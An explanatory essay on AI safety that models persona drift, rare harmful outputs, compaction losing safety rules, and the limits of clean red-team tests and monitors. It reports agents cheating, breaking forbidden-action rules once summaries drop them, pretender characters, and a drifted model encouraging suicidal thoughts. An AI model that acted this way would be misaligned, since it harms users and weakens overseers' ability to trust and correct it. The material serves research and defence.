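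The mixture has to update by Bayes' rule, which models follow only roughly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using simple synthetic data whose order carries no information. In their example, a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and has to predict the result of another. If the model first makes up results for some of the missing patients, its prediction should not change on average, because invented patients add no knowledge. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all violated this in some settings. Their average predictions stayed the same over short stretches of their own samples but drifted over longer ones.

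Those models are old, and predicting coin-like outcomes is very different from inferring an author. But short tests of an agent would miss drift that appears only on long samples. The drift could also favour the good authors, since the experiments don't show which way it would go.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that current models aren't exactly Bayesian but argues that they can stay close to Bayesian prediction on average, as measured by KL divergence. A model can be close on average and still greatly misjudge the chance of harm from rare authors. Suppose one author should be assumed to write the whole run, but a model acts as if a new author arrives at every step. Counting only whether each action is harmful, the KL divergence between the two predictions is about 0.7 nats over all 10,000 actions, or 0.00007 nats per action. This error makes harm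 95 times as likely, but it would be too small to notice among a language model's ordinary prediction errors.

### The dispute over the Waluigi effect

Commenters on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* debated this question. Nardo had conjectured that the pretender eventually reveals itself if a conversation is long enough, and called that character an attractor state. The stronger technical term is an absorbing state, which a process can enter but never leave.

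The first reply was that a possible exit at every step doesn't make an eventual exit certain. In one commenter's example, the good character always writes A, the bad one writes A or B with equal chance, and each starts with a weight of 50%. Every A doubles the odds on the good character, so the chance of a B at the next step shrinks. As the run gets longer, the chance of ever seeing a B approaches 50%, the bad character's starting weight. This is the one-author-per-run case with a much larger w.

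Defenders of the conjecture answered that the reply assumes perfect memory. If the context holds only the last ten letters, the bad character's weight can never fall below 1 in 1,025, its value after ten A's. Each new letter then has a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B. At that rate, a B becomes more likely than not within about 1,420 letters and certain in the long run. If the bad character also writes only B's after its first B, the context soon fills with B's and the model never returns to the good character.

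A finite context keeps the hazard, the chance that the next action is harmful, from falling to zero. Its minimum depends on how much evidence fits into the context. In the running example, the hazard for a model that sees only its last 1,000 actions falls no lower than 1 in 2.3 billion, and the model would need about 1.6 billion actions to reach an even chance of harm. Over a run of 10,000 actions, forgetting the earlier ones makes practically no difference.

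More patient authors, who do harm less often, are harder to rule out. For a context of 1,000 actions, the riskiest author does harm about once in 1,000 actions, which is rare enough that the context often shows no harm but frequent enough to matter over a long run. With the same weight of 0.001, that author gives a 0.4% chance of harm over 10,000 actions, four times what perfect memory would allow. An even more patient author would leave less evidence, but would do harm so rarely that the total risk would be lower.

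Nardo conceded that the first reply was probably right about the mathematics, but suggested that training has already removed bad characters who misbehave at random, and that those left behave perfectly until a particular phrase triggers them. Good behavior before such a phrase appears would then be no evidence that the character is good, though those steps would also carry no risk. The risk would depend on how often such phrases appear in the context, so a longer run would be riskier mostly because the agent reads more outside text.

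Nardo also gave up the claim that collapse is inevitable. A model can get stuck in other states, for instance by repeating one word forever, and Nardo described the bad characters as only approximately absorbing. That seems right for the erratic author too. If the model's context holds only its last 100 actions and it takes 100 harmless actions in a row, the context no longer contains evidence of the earlier harm, and the model goes back to sampling mostly from the ordinary authors.

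A more basic objection in the thread than the one about memory is that the mixture may not contain someone who stays good forever, although the first reply assumes it does. A predictor of human text learns what tends to come next given what came before, and according to some commenters, good characters in fiction turn out to be villains more often than the reverse. Others pointed out that writers usually plant clues before such a twist, so a long stretch without clues should still count in the character's favour. Which effect is larger depends on how stories are written and can't be determined from probability theory.

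The evidence for the conjecture was weak. Nardo relied on transcripts in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile and never became polite again, but people shared those conversations because they had gone wrong. A commenter who had never seen such a collapse suspected that the examples of quick collapse were cherry-picked. Measurements of persona drift in long conversations are better evidence.

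*A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it* proposes a different way to reach the same outcome, using the example of a model that imitates helpful scientists. Some of the processes the model simulates may be more agentic and more aware of their situation than others. These processes might use their influence over the current token to gain more influence over later ones, until powerful agents dominate the text. In an exact mixture, no component can gain weight on average, because its gains in some runs are offset by losses in others. The scenario therefore requires a model that departs from Bayes' rule in a way that favours such agents.

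### When does harm become certain?

The dispute is really about the sum of the hazards. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, who studied agents that overlook earlier safety instructions, prove the general rule. If the hazard at step k is at least ε(k) whatever has happened so far, and the sum of the ε(k) over all steps is infinite, then harm happens sooner or later with probability 1. The proof is short. At each step, the chance of having stayed safe shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − ε(k), which is never more than e^(−ε(k)). After n steps, it is at most

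e^−[ε(1) + ε(2) + … + ε(n)]

and this goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. The steps don't have to be independent.

In the simplest case, the hazard never drops below a fixed ε, so the chance of harm in n steps is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Li and colleagues prove the same bound for n turns of a conversation.

A run can stay safe forever even if its hazard is always above zero. Shen and colleagues give the example of a hazard that halves with each action, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... These hazards add up to 1, and about 29% of such runs stay safe forever. A milder example is the mixture in which the erratic author, if sampled, stays for the whole run and all the other authors are harmless. The hazards there add up to roughly 0.001, so 99.9% of runs stay safe forever.

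A hazard that falls towards zero isn't enough for safety, because it may fall too slowly. With the curve fitted to task failures, the hazards over a task of length t add up to (t/s)^κ. This total grows without limit for any κ above zero, so the chance of failure approaches 1 as the task gets longer. For κ between 0.6 and 0.9, a task ten times as long has 4 to 8 times the total hazard, compared with 10 times if the hazard were constant.

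Whether harm eventually becomes certain is a poor guide to the risk in an actual run. If the ordinary authors in the example do harm once in a million steps, that rate puts a fixed floor under the hazard, so harm is certain in a long enough run. If their rate is exactly zero, harm almost never happens, however long the run. No finite test could distinguish a rate of zero from a small enough positive one. Over 10,000 actions, the chance of harm is about 1.1% at the one-in-a-million rate and 0.1% at the zero rate. This difference matters, but it is much smaller than the difference between certain and almost impossible. When every hazard is small, the chance of harm in a run is close to 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazards over the run's actual length.

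Shen and colleagues also count only the steps at which harm is possible. An agent that spends most of its 10,000 actions reading files may have only 50 chances to delete one. With a new author at every step, its chance of harm would then be 0.05% rather than 9.5%.

### A thousand runs

If a company runs an agent 1,000 times, with 10,000 actions per run, it should expect 100 harmful acts in total, however long each author stays. Those acts will be spread over about 95 runs if there is a new author at every step, about 61 if there is a new author every 100 steps, and about one if the same author stays for the whole run.

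Keeping one author for a whole run therefore protects a single run much better than it protects the company. The model draws a new author for each run, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs gets the erratic author is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The risk builds up across runs just as it did across steps when the model drew a new author at every step.

Harm is easier to stop when one author lasts the whole run. Suppose a monitor catches every harmful act just after it happens and ends the run. With one author per run, the expected total drops from 100 harmful acts to one. It drops only to 61 with a new author every 100 steps, and to 95 with a new author at every step, because those runs would rarely have included a second harmful act. If the first harmful act is already a disaster, ending the run afterwards doesn't help in any of these cases, and something has to block the action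 before it takes effect.

If ordinary authors also do harm once in a million steps, then about ten of the 1,000 runs with one author each will include harm by an ordinary author, nearly always a single act. In about one run, the erratic author will do harm a hundred times. Ordinary authors would therefore account for most of the harmful runs but only about a tenth of the harmful acts.

These figures treat the runs as independent once the weight is fixed. But the runs usually share a model and a prompt, so an error in the weight affects all of them. If something in the shared prompt raises the erratic author's weight from 0.1% to 1%, the company should expect ten runs like that instead of one.

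## Does the model keep one character through a long run, and can a prompt hold it there?

Developers want the model to play a well-behaved character throughout every run. They can train it to stay in character, but writing a persona prompt is easier. A persona prompt describes the character the model should play, for example "You are a careful engineer who asks before deleting anything". It usually goes in the system prompt, a block of instructions at the start of the context that models are trained to prioritise.

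### What a persona prompt does to the odds

A persona prompt is evidence about who is writing. In an exact mixture, it multiplies the odds on each author by a likelihood ratio, as the rude message did in the office example. Suppose the erratic author starts with a weight of 0.001 and does harm in one of every 100 actions. If a description of a careful engineer is 100 times as likely to come before text by the ordinary authors as before text by the erratic author, using it as the prompt lowers the odds on the erratic author from 1:999 to 1:99,900. Over 10,000 actions, the chance of any harm falls from 9.5% to 0.1% if the model draws a new author at every step, and from 0.1% to 0.001% if it keeps one author throughout.

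A prompt can't reduce the odds of a careless author to zero, because a careless person can also write text that is introduced as careful. A longer prompt helps only if it adds information. Once a text contains one request for care, it is likely to contain another whether or not the author is careful, so a fifth request is very weak evidence about the author.

The prompt also has to stay in the context. If it drops out after 5,000 actions and the model draws a new author at every step, the chance of harm over the run goes back up to nearly 5%. While the prompt stays, Bayes' rule gives it full weight no matter how much text follows. A thousand file listings that are equally likely under every author don't change the odds between authors. So if a persona fades during a long run, either the later text was evidence against it or the model is no longer making full use of the earlier text.

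### Does describing a good character invite its opposite?

The factor of 100 depends on the assumption that the erratic author visibly differs from the description. But a character who only pretends to be careful fits the description as well as one who really is careful. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo gave three reasons to expect such characters. First, people tend to write rules down where somebody breaks them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that users discuss them. Second, most of the information in a character sketch is needed to pick out the traits, so describing a character with the opposite traits takes little extra information. Third, stories that introduce a hero usually introduce a villain with the opposite qualities.

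Part of this argument follows directly from Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a description fits sincere characters and pretenders equally well, and fits everyone else 100 times less well:

| Characters | Weight before the prompt | Weight after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 10% | 90.9% |
| Pretenders | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Everyone else | 89.9% | 8.2% |

There is still one pretender for every hundred sincere characters, but the pretenders' total weight has gone up ninefold. If 1% of the other characters are openly harmful, the total weight of harmful characters stays at about 1%, but most of them are now pretending, whereas most were openly harmful before the prompt.

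We need experiments to find out how many pretenders a real model contains. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents built on seven models a standing rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. The agents took the forbidden action in 47% of runs without the rule, and in none of 189 runs with the rule in the context. If stating a rule mainly made the model act like a rule-breaker, the rate should have gone up.

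These were post-trained models, which have learned to treat a rule as an instruction rather than as the opening of a story, so a base model might behave differently. The runs were also short, and 189 of them would probably miss a character that only pretends to follow the rule if it appears in one run in a thousand. Still, Nardo claimed that the opposite character becomes easy to bring out, and these agents showed no sign of it.

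### How much contrary evidence a prompt can withstand

Wolf and colleagues worked out how much misleading text it takes to overcome a model's good behaviour. In their analysis, α is the starting weight of the ill-behaved component of the mixture. β is a lower limit on the average evidence, in nats, that each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component gives that it came from that component rather than the well-behaved one.

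The log odds on the ill-behaved component start at about −log(1/α). If each sentence adds β, they reach zero, which means even odds, after

n = log(1/α) / β

sentences. Past this threshold, the model's behaviour quickly approaches that of the ill-behaved component. The proof needs slightly more text, because it has to guarantee that the model gets within some chosen distance of that component's behaviour.

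The threshold depends on the weight α only through its logarithm, so making bad behaviour rarer helps little. If β is 20, making the ill-behaved component 485 million times rarer raises the threshold by only one sentence. When two components are easy to tell apart, a little text is enough to identify one of them, even if it was very rare at first.

A second theorem covers a model that starts with a prompt written to encourage good behaviour. The length of misleading text that is sure to overcome this prompt grows by roughly β′/β sentences for each sentence of the prompt, where β′ is an upper limit on the same kind of evidence. A smaller term grows with the square root of the prompt's length. Doubling the prompt's length therefore at most about doubles the protection it gives, and no finite prompt gives complete protection. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies protect against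 misleading text in a similar way, because they are also evidence for the well-behaved component.

In 2023, the researchers estimated these quantities for Llama 2 13B chat, an open model now mainly of historical interest. Nobody can extract a model's true components, so they used a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. They estimated β at about 20 and β′ at about 30. In a separate fit, they estimated the threshold at about three sentences, and a prompt encouraging good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence.

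These estimates don't agree well. A β of 20 and a threshold of three sentences would imply a log(1/α) of 60, but Wolf and colleagues suggest values between 18 and 30. Even at 30, α would be about ten trillion times larger than at 60. The threshold is more useful because they observed the model's behaviour change after about that much text, whereas they extrapolated α.

The theorems are about text that somebody has chosen to mislead the model. In an ordinary run nobody does this, but the outside text an agent reads could still slightly favour an unwanted author. If a persona prompt provides 10 nats of evidence against that author and each new observation provides 0.01 nats in the author's favour, 1,000 observations cancel the prompt's effect. We can't determine from the theory whether real observations favour such an author, so we have to measure how models behave over long runs.

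### Which conversations move a model away from the Assistant?

Researchers call a model's gradual movement away from its starting or assigned persona "persona drift". *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts early work in which Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked drift in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the three open models that played 275 roles in the experiment described earlier. For each model, they took the average activation when it behaved as its usual Assistant and subtracted the average over the roles it fully adopted. The difference gives a direction, the Assistant axis, and a reply's position along it shows how Assistant-like the model is at that point.

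Three other models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. In conversations about coding or writing, the tested models drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's normal range. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user. Questions about the model's inner experience and disclosures of emotional distress were among the messages that moved the models furthest, while requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept them near the Assistant.

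In a long run, it matters whether drift accumulates. A statistical summary of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the one before. This suggests that the model's position depended mostly on the latest message and only weakly on its earlier position, although the two influences are hard to separate completely because users respond to what came earlier. If so, a model that had drifted during a philosophical conversation would largely return to its usual character when the user asked for help with a spreadsheet.

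The model's character seems to depend largely on the current context. It changes too much with the subject for the model to have kept one author for the whole run, and the latest message predicts how it changes, which would not happen if the model drew a new author at random at every step. Agents that meet the same kind of text will therefore tend to drift in the same direction, and starting a fresh run gives little protection if it leads to the same text.

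### Is a model that has drifted more harmful?

Lu and colleagues had a model play one of the 275 roles and answer a harmless question, then asked it a harmful one. They used 2,750 openings and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between the model's position on the axis in its first reply and how often it later gave a harmful answer was between 0.39 and 0.52.

Position on the Assistant axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Replies close to the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Further away, the result depended on the role. For example, angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers. Because harmful answers are possible but not likely far from the Assistant end, a monitor that tracked only this axis would raise many false alarms.

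The researchers also tested a way to hold models in place, which they call activation capping. At each token, the program measures the component of the activation h along the axis v and, if it is below a minimum τ, raises it to that minimum:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the component is already above τ, nothing changes. The researchers set τ at roughly the typical value for the Assistant and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the cap on prompts that tell a model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. It reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

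Before capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 88% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 35%. But the prompts were written to change the persona, and drift in an ordinary conversation may be easier to stop. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping prevented this. Nobody has shown whether capping also reduces harmful acts that appear only once in thousands of runs.

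### What happens to a character assigned by a prompt?

The models in the drift conversations had no persona prompt. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models a system prompt assigning one of eight fictional characters, including Michael Scott from *The Office*, the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The conversations lasted more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats. Half were interviews about the character's life and tastes, and half were ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day itinerary for Lyon.

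The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and gave the model the same test questions at each. The assigned character faded in both kinds of conversation, but faster in those with ordinary requests. Answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's known traits and towards those of the same model without a persona. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the model with the persona from the model without it. Every conversation fitted easily into the model's context window, so the prompt was still there. Larger models lost less of the character, though even the largest lost some of it.

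Both explanations for fading probably play a part. Requests for shortbread recipes usually go to AI assistants, not vampires, so each one is some evidence that the speaker is really an assistant. Interview questions addressed to Lestat shouldn't have this effect, yet the character faded in interviews too, which suggests that the models used the prompt less as it got further back in the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews a common explanation, attention decay, in which later text competes with the system prompt for the model's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens) as the conversation grows.

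In this experiment, the drift made the models safer. Models playing a character at first refused fewer harmful requests than the same models with no character, but over 100 rounds their refusals rose towards the normal level. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about causing pain in the first round but refused it after 102 rounds. In the interviews, the models also began to refuse harmless questions more often, including one about how to stage a massacre for a television show.

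These results don't support Nardo's conjecture that long conversations end with the opposite of the assigned character, because the models moved towards their usual Assistant character. But several of the assigned characters were villains, so the experiment was a poor test of whether a good character eventually turns bad.

Drift towards the Assistant helps when the Assistant is safer than the assigned persona, but it removes the extra care when the prompt describes someone more careful than the Assistant. After 100 invoices, an agent told to play a cautious accountant who checks every payment twice might check payments only as often as the model would by default.

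### Do agents that use tools drift too?

An agent's context consists largely of commands, files and error messages, so results from conversations may not apply to agents. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents, including one of 9,643 agent steps. At various points they asked the model an unrelated question in a temporary copy of the context, so that the question could not affect the session. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model would typically deny having preferences if the context contained meaningless filler, but might pick Python if it contained a real session.

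A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched an assistant's usual manner. On the session of 9,643 steps, scores for 17 of 23 models differed by at least 0.3 points between the real context and the filler. However, a Claude model had written this session, and every model was given it as its own past. The drift was present at the first measurement and did not grow after that. Text from an unrelated session, or the same session in shuffled order, had about the same effect. The amount of drift varied widely between models. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

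The amount of drift across all 57 sessions is uncertain. The main judge's scores showed an average drift of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but scores from five judge models differed even on the direction, and the combined scores from two of them showed no drift. The models also continued to identify themselves correctly as AI, and naming a favourite language is not obviously a fault. Ding and colleagues show that real work changes how an agent talks, but they do not show that it brings out a more harmful character.

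Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps a model close to the Assistant. This conflicts with Ding and colleagues' result less than it seems, because Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about something else. A model could behave as a normal Assistant while coding and still answer personal questions differently.

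An agent's actions would be better evidence than its descriptions of itself. *THEATRON* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make long series of decisions based on market news and prices, sets out what researchers would have to show before concluding that a persona prompt controls actions. Runs with the persona must differ from runs without one by more than chance, repeated runs with the same persona must resemble each other, and different personas must act differently. The agent must also respond to events, because one that buys every day regardless of the news would look very consistent, and its choices must match what the persona implies.

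### How a character can vanish at once

In February 2026, an always-on personal assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, replied to an ordinary greeting from its user as though Paul were somebody else. It had been answering a series of automatic check-ins, and the user at first suspected that these had gradually weakened the persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traced the failure to the software around the model, which had sent the persona prompt only at the start of the session. On every later turn, the model's input included its earlier conversation as Paul but no longer included the persona prompt.

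Fraile Navarro then ran the agent with and without this fault. When the software sent the persona prompt on every turn, the agent stayed in character in all 20 sessions. When it sent the prompt only once, the agent broke character in 37 of 40 sessions. One automatic check-in was enough to cause the failure, and fifteen made it no more likely. Every time Fraile Navarro restored the prompt, the agent returned to the Paul persona.

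The conversation alone was sometimes enough to keep the agent in character. The agent continued to treat itself as Paul in all 20 sessions where the last exchange before the prompt disappeared was a personal conversation with a human rather than an automatic check-in. This is expected if the model samples from a mixture of authors, because an exchange in Paul's voice is evidence that Paul is speaking, while a routine check-in could come from any assistant.

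A change of character can be hard to notice. Of the agents that had lost the prompt, 18 seemed to recover after the user corrected them and went back to normal conversation. When asked who was speaking, all 17 agents that still had the prompt answered as Paul. Only one of the 18 did, and most of the rest answered as Claude. An overseer reading their transcripts would have seen nothing wrong before that question.

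Paul may have stayed in character more reliably than Lestat partly because Paul's sessions were much shorter, with at most 15 check-ins. The part of the system prompt that disappeared, which included the persona and instructions for the check-ins, was also about 17,000 characters long, far longer than a short persona description. If longer prompts give more protection, as the theory of Wolf and colleagues suggests, that length could have helped too. Paul's 20 sessions without a failure also do not rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

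In Paul's case, as in the conversations with Lestat, the model that lost its persona returned to the trained Assistant rather than becoming a malicious character. A context that already contains bad behaviour is more worrying, because a record of earlier unsafe actions can make further ones more likely. However, *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) found that the best-aligned models still chose no unsafe actions when their prompt was neutral.

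### What gets lost when an agent summarises its work?

Long runs eventually fill the context window. Most agent programs then ask the model to summarise its work, delete the old context and continue from the summary, a process known as compaction. Ding and colleagues found that compaction neither restored the original persona nor made the drift worse. They compared agents before and after 169 compactions, and the agents' manner changed by an average of only 0.03 points. The mixture gave reason to expect a larger change, because a summary could discard the evidence that keeps an unwanted author's weight low.

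Rules survive summarising much less well. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, even though the instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for lasting constraints. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a missing rule rarely returns. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted only 0.5. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports a similar decline for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which retained 53% of its safety rules after one round of summarising and 10% after five.

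Salle and colleagues also found that in 44 real coding sessions, the summaries lost 6% of users' requests for features, but about 36% of their instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its own files what it is supposed to build, but a request not to touch the payments folder, for example, may exist only in the conversation.

Losing a rule leads to harm only if the agent would not have followed it without being told. In Chen's experiment, no agent broke a rule that was in its context, but violations rose to 30% after a single compaction. A panel of judge models checked whether the rule had survived in 81 of the summaries. Agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, and broke it 40% of the time when the summary left it out.

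These summaries were deliberately short, which made the loss worse. Violations of arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of norms that models learn in training, such as protecting personal data, rose by 6. Compaction had no effect when the policy was in a system prompt that the program preserved.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of shortening the context from the effect of losing the rules. Five models carried out routine tasks, such as preparing to roll back a faulty software release, in which a forbidden shortcut became available partway through. On the four tasks most likely to show the effect, the agents never took the shortcut when they had the full context or a summary that kept the rules. When the researchers removed the rules from the summary, the agents took it in 87% of runs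 on those four tasks and 62% across ten tasks.

All of this can happen without the model imitating a rare author. The agent that emails a contract to an outside lawyer after losing the rule against it is doing what an ordinary helpful assistant does when asked. Forgetting doesn't explain every violation, however, because the agents that cheated in the experiments of Salle and colleagues had started cheating before their first compaction.

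A short reminder can restore lost rules. When Chen had the program copy the rule back into the context after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens, violations returned to zero. Ding and colleagues similarly restored the usual manner of nearly all their models with a reminder of about 78 tokens, though other reminders of the original instructions worked as well.

Compaction also limits what an overseer can learn from a clean record. In the one-author example, each harmless action made a later harmful one less likely, because the record was evidence about the author. But if an agent behaved well only because it could see a rule, an overseer can't use its record to predict what it will do once the rule is gone. Chen describes an agent that refuses early in a session to send the contract to the outside lawyer, but sends it when asked again after the program has compacted its context.

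## How likely are rare harmful outputs, and how can they be measured?

The weights and harm rates in the examples so far were invented. A developer could estimate real ones by running a model many times and counting the harmful outputs. When harm is rare, though, the count is usually zero, and what can be concluded from a zero depends on how many independent chances the model had to do harm.

### What a clean test shows

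Suppose a model gives N independent answers, each with the same probability p of being harmful, and none of them is. This happens with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/N

because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were above 3/N, a clean result would come up less than 5% of the time, so statisticians treat 3/N as an upper bound with 95% confidence. A clean test of 300 answers puts the rate below 1%. Putting it below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean answers.

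Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* how much a test with no harmful outputs should change someone's beliefs about a model's harm rate. AdvBench, a common test set, has 520 harmful prompts. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on AdvBench divides the odds on the higher rate by about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result is likely in both cases and lowers those odds by only 23%. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000 and the alternative is half that, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds on the higher rate.

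The zeros that developers publish can be harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zeros reported by several companies. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts in its Gemini report, depending on the task. None of these counts can be used directly as N, and a 0% reported without a count might be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

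### Counting actions or counting runs

For an agent, N could be the number of actions or the number of runs. Suppose the agent has completed 30 runs of 10,000 actions each without doing harm. If the model draws a new author at every step, the test contains 300,000 independent trials and shows that the chance of harm per action is below one in 100,000. If the model keeps one author for each run, it has drawn only 30 authors, and the test shows only that the weight of authors who would do harm during a run is below about 9.5%. With a true weight of 0.1%, all 30 runs would be free of harm 97% of the time. Showing that the weight is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without harm.

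Those runs don't all have to be long. The erratic author from the earlier examples does harm in one of every 100 actions, and so usually gives itself away early. The same 300,000 actions show much more about this author if the tester divides them into more runs:

| How the tester divides 300,000 clean actions | Upper bound on the erratic author's weight |
|---|---|
| 30 runs of 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 300 runs of 1,000 | 1.0% |
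| 3,000 runs of 100 | 0.16% |
| 30,000 runs of 10 | 0.10% |

Even a large number of short runs will miss a character that appears only in contexts that arise late in a long run. For example, an agent in a run of 100 actions never works from a summary of a summary, and it never reads the web page that it would have opened at step 4,000. A tester therefore needs many short runs to check which authors the model starts with, and some long runs to check how those authors change later.

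The choice of unit matters even more for harm that takes several steps. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests that divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. In one example, a hidden variable fixed at the start determines whether every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If the variable is favourable in one run out of 1,000, separate tests of two milestones will each show a success rate of 0.1%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of one run in a million for completing both milestones, but the actual rate is one in 1,000.

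An author who stays for a whole run is a hidden variable of this kind. In the earlier examples, keeping one author made harm less likely, because one bad action was enough to cause it. But a plan that needs five bad actions in a row is far more likely to succeed if the same author takes all five.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured rare harmful answers by repeated sampling. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, without jailbreaks. Each of five post-trained models answered every request once by greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and then 10,000 more times with ordinary random sampling. A judge model scored every answer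 from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo went from one request to about 56, and Llama-3.1-8B from five to about 230. The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked slightly safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after 1,000 samples per request.

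The last column gives the share of requests with at least one answer flagged as harmful, which is much higher than the share of answers that are harmful. If a model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, that request has a 63% chance of being counted. But if the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would be counted even for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

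As Angell and colleagues acknowledge, judge models make mistakes, and these matter most for the rarest harm. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, about 99% of the flagged answers are false alarms. The judge was probably more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Even if every Olmo answer it flagged were a false alarm, spread evenly over the requests, it would have wrongly flagged only about one answer in 50,000. Other models may write more answers that confuse the judge, for instance by refusing and then adding some general information. People can read the flagged answers and remove the false alarms, but this doesn't recover harmful answers that the judge missed.

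These results show that post-training left many harmful answers in the tail, the set of outputs with very low but non-zero probability. They are weaker evidence that the model occasionally takes on a malicious character, because the user asked for harm in every case, and an assistant that is too eager to help would write much the same answer as a malicious one.

### How importance sampling works

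With a harm rate of one in 10,000, a test of 500 answers would usually find nothing. Importance sampling gets around this by sampling from a different model that does harm more often, then correcting for the difference. Call the original model's probability of an answer p(x) and the substitute's q(x). Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The rate of harm in the original model is the average of h(x) over its own answers, and multiplying and dividing by q(x) turns this into an average over the substitute's answers:

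rate = Σ p(x)·h(x) = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·h(x)

The sums run over all possible answers. In practice, the researcher draws k answers from the substitute and calculates

estimate = (1/k) · Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ)

A harmful answer that the substitute gives 1,000 times as often as the original therefore gets a weight of 0.001. Suppose one in 10,000 of the original's answers is harmful, and one in 10 of the substitute's. About 50 of 500 answers from the substitute will then be harmful. If each has a weight of 0.001, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate for the original, 0.0001. Finding 50 harmful answers from the original would have taken about 500,000 samples.

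Angell and colleagues built the substitute from the original model itself. They used harmful and harmless instructions to find a direction for refusing, in the same way as a persona vector, and removed part of it from the activations to get a copy that refused less. They then brought the copy closer to the original by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities and by letting the copy write only the first tokens of an answer before the original took over. A stronger change produces more harmful answers but makes them less like the answers the original would give, so the researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose a compromise combination of settings, which they then applied to all of them.

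With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. It generally matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reduction is smaller than in the invented example because real weights are unequal, so a few answers with large weights can dominate the total.

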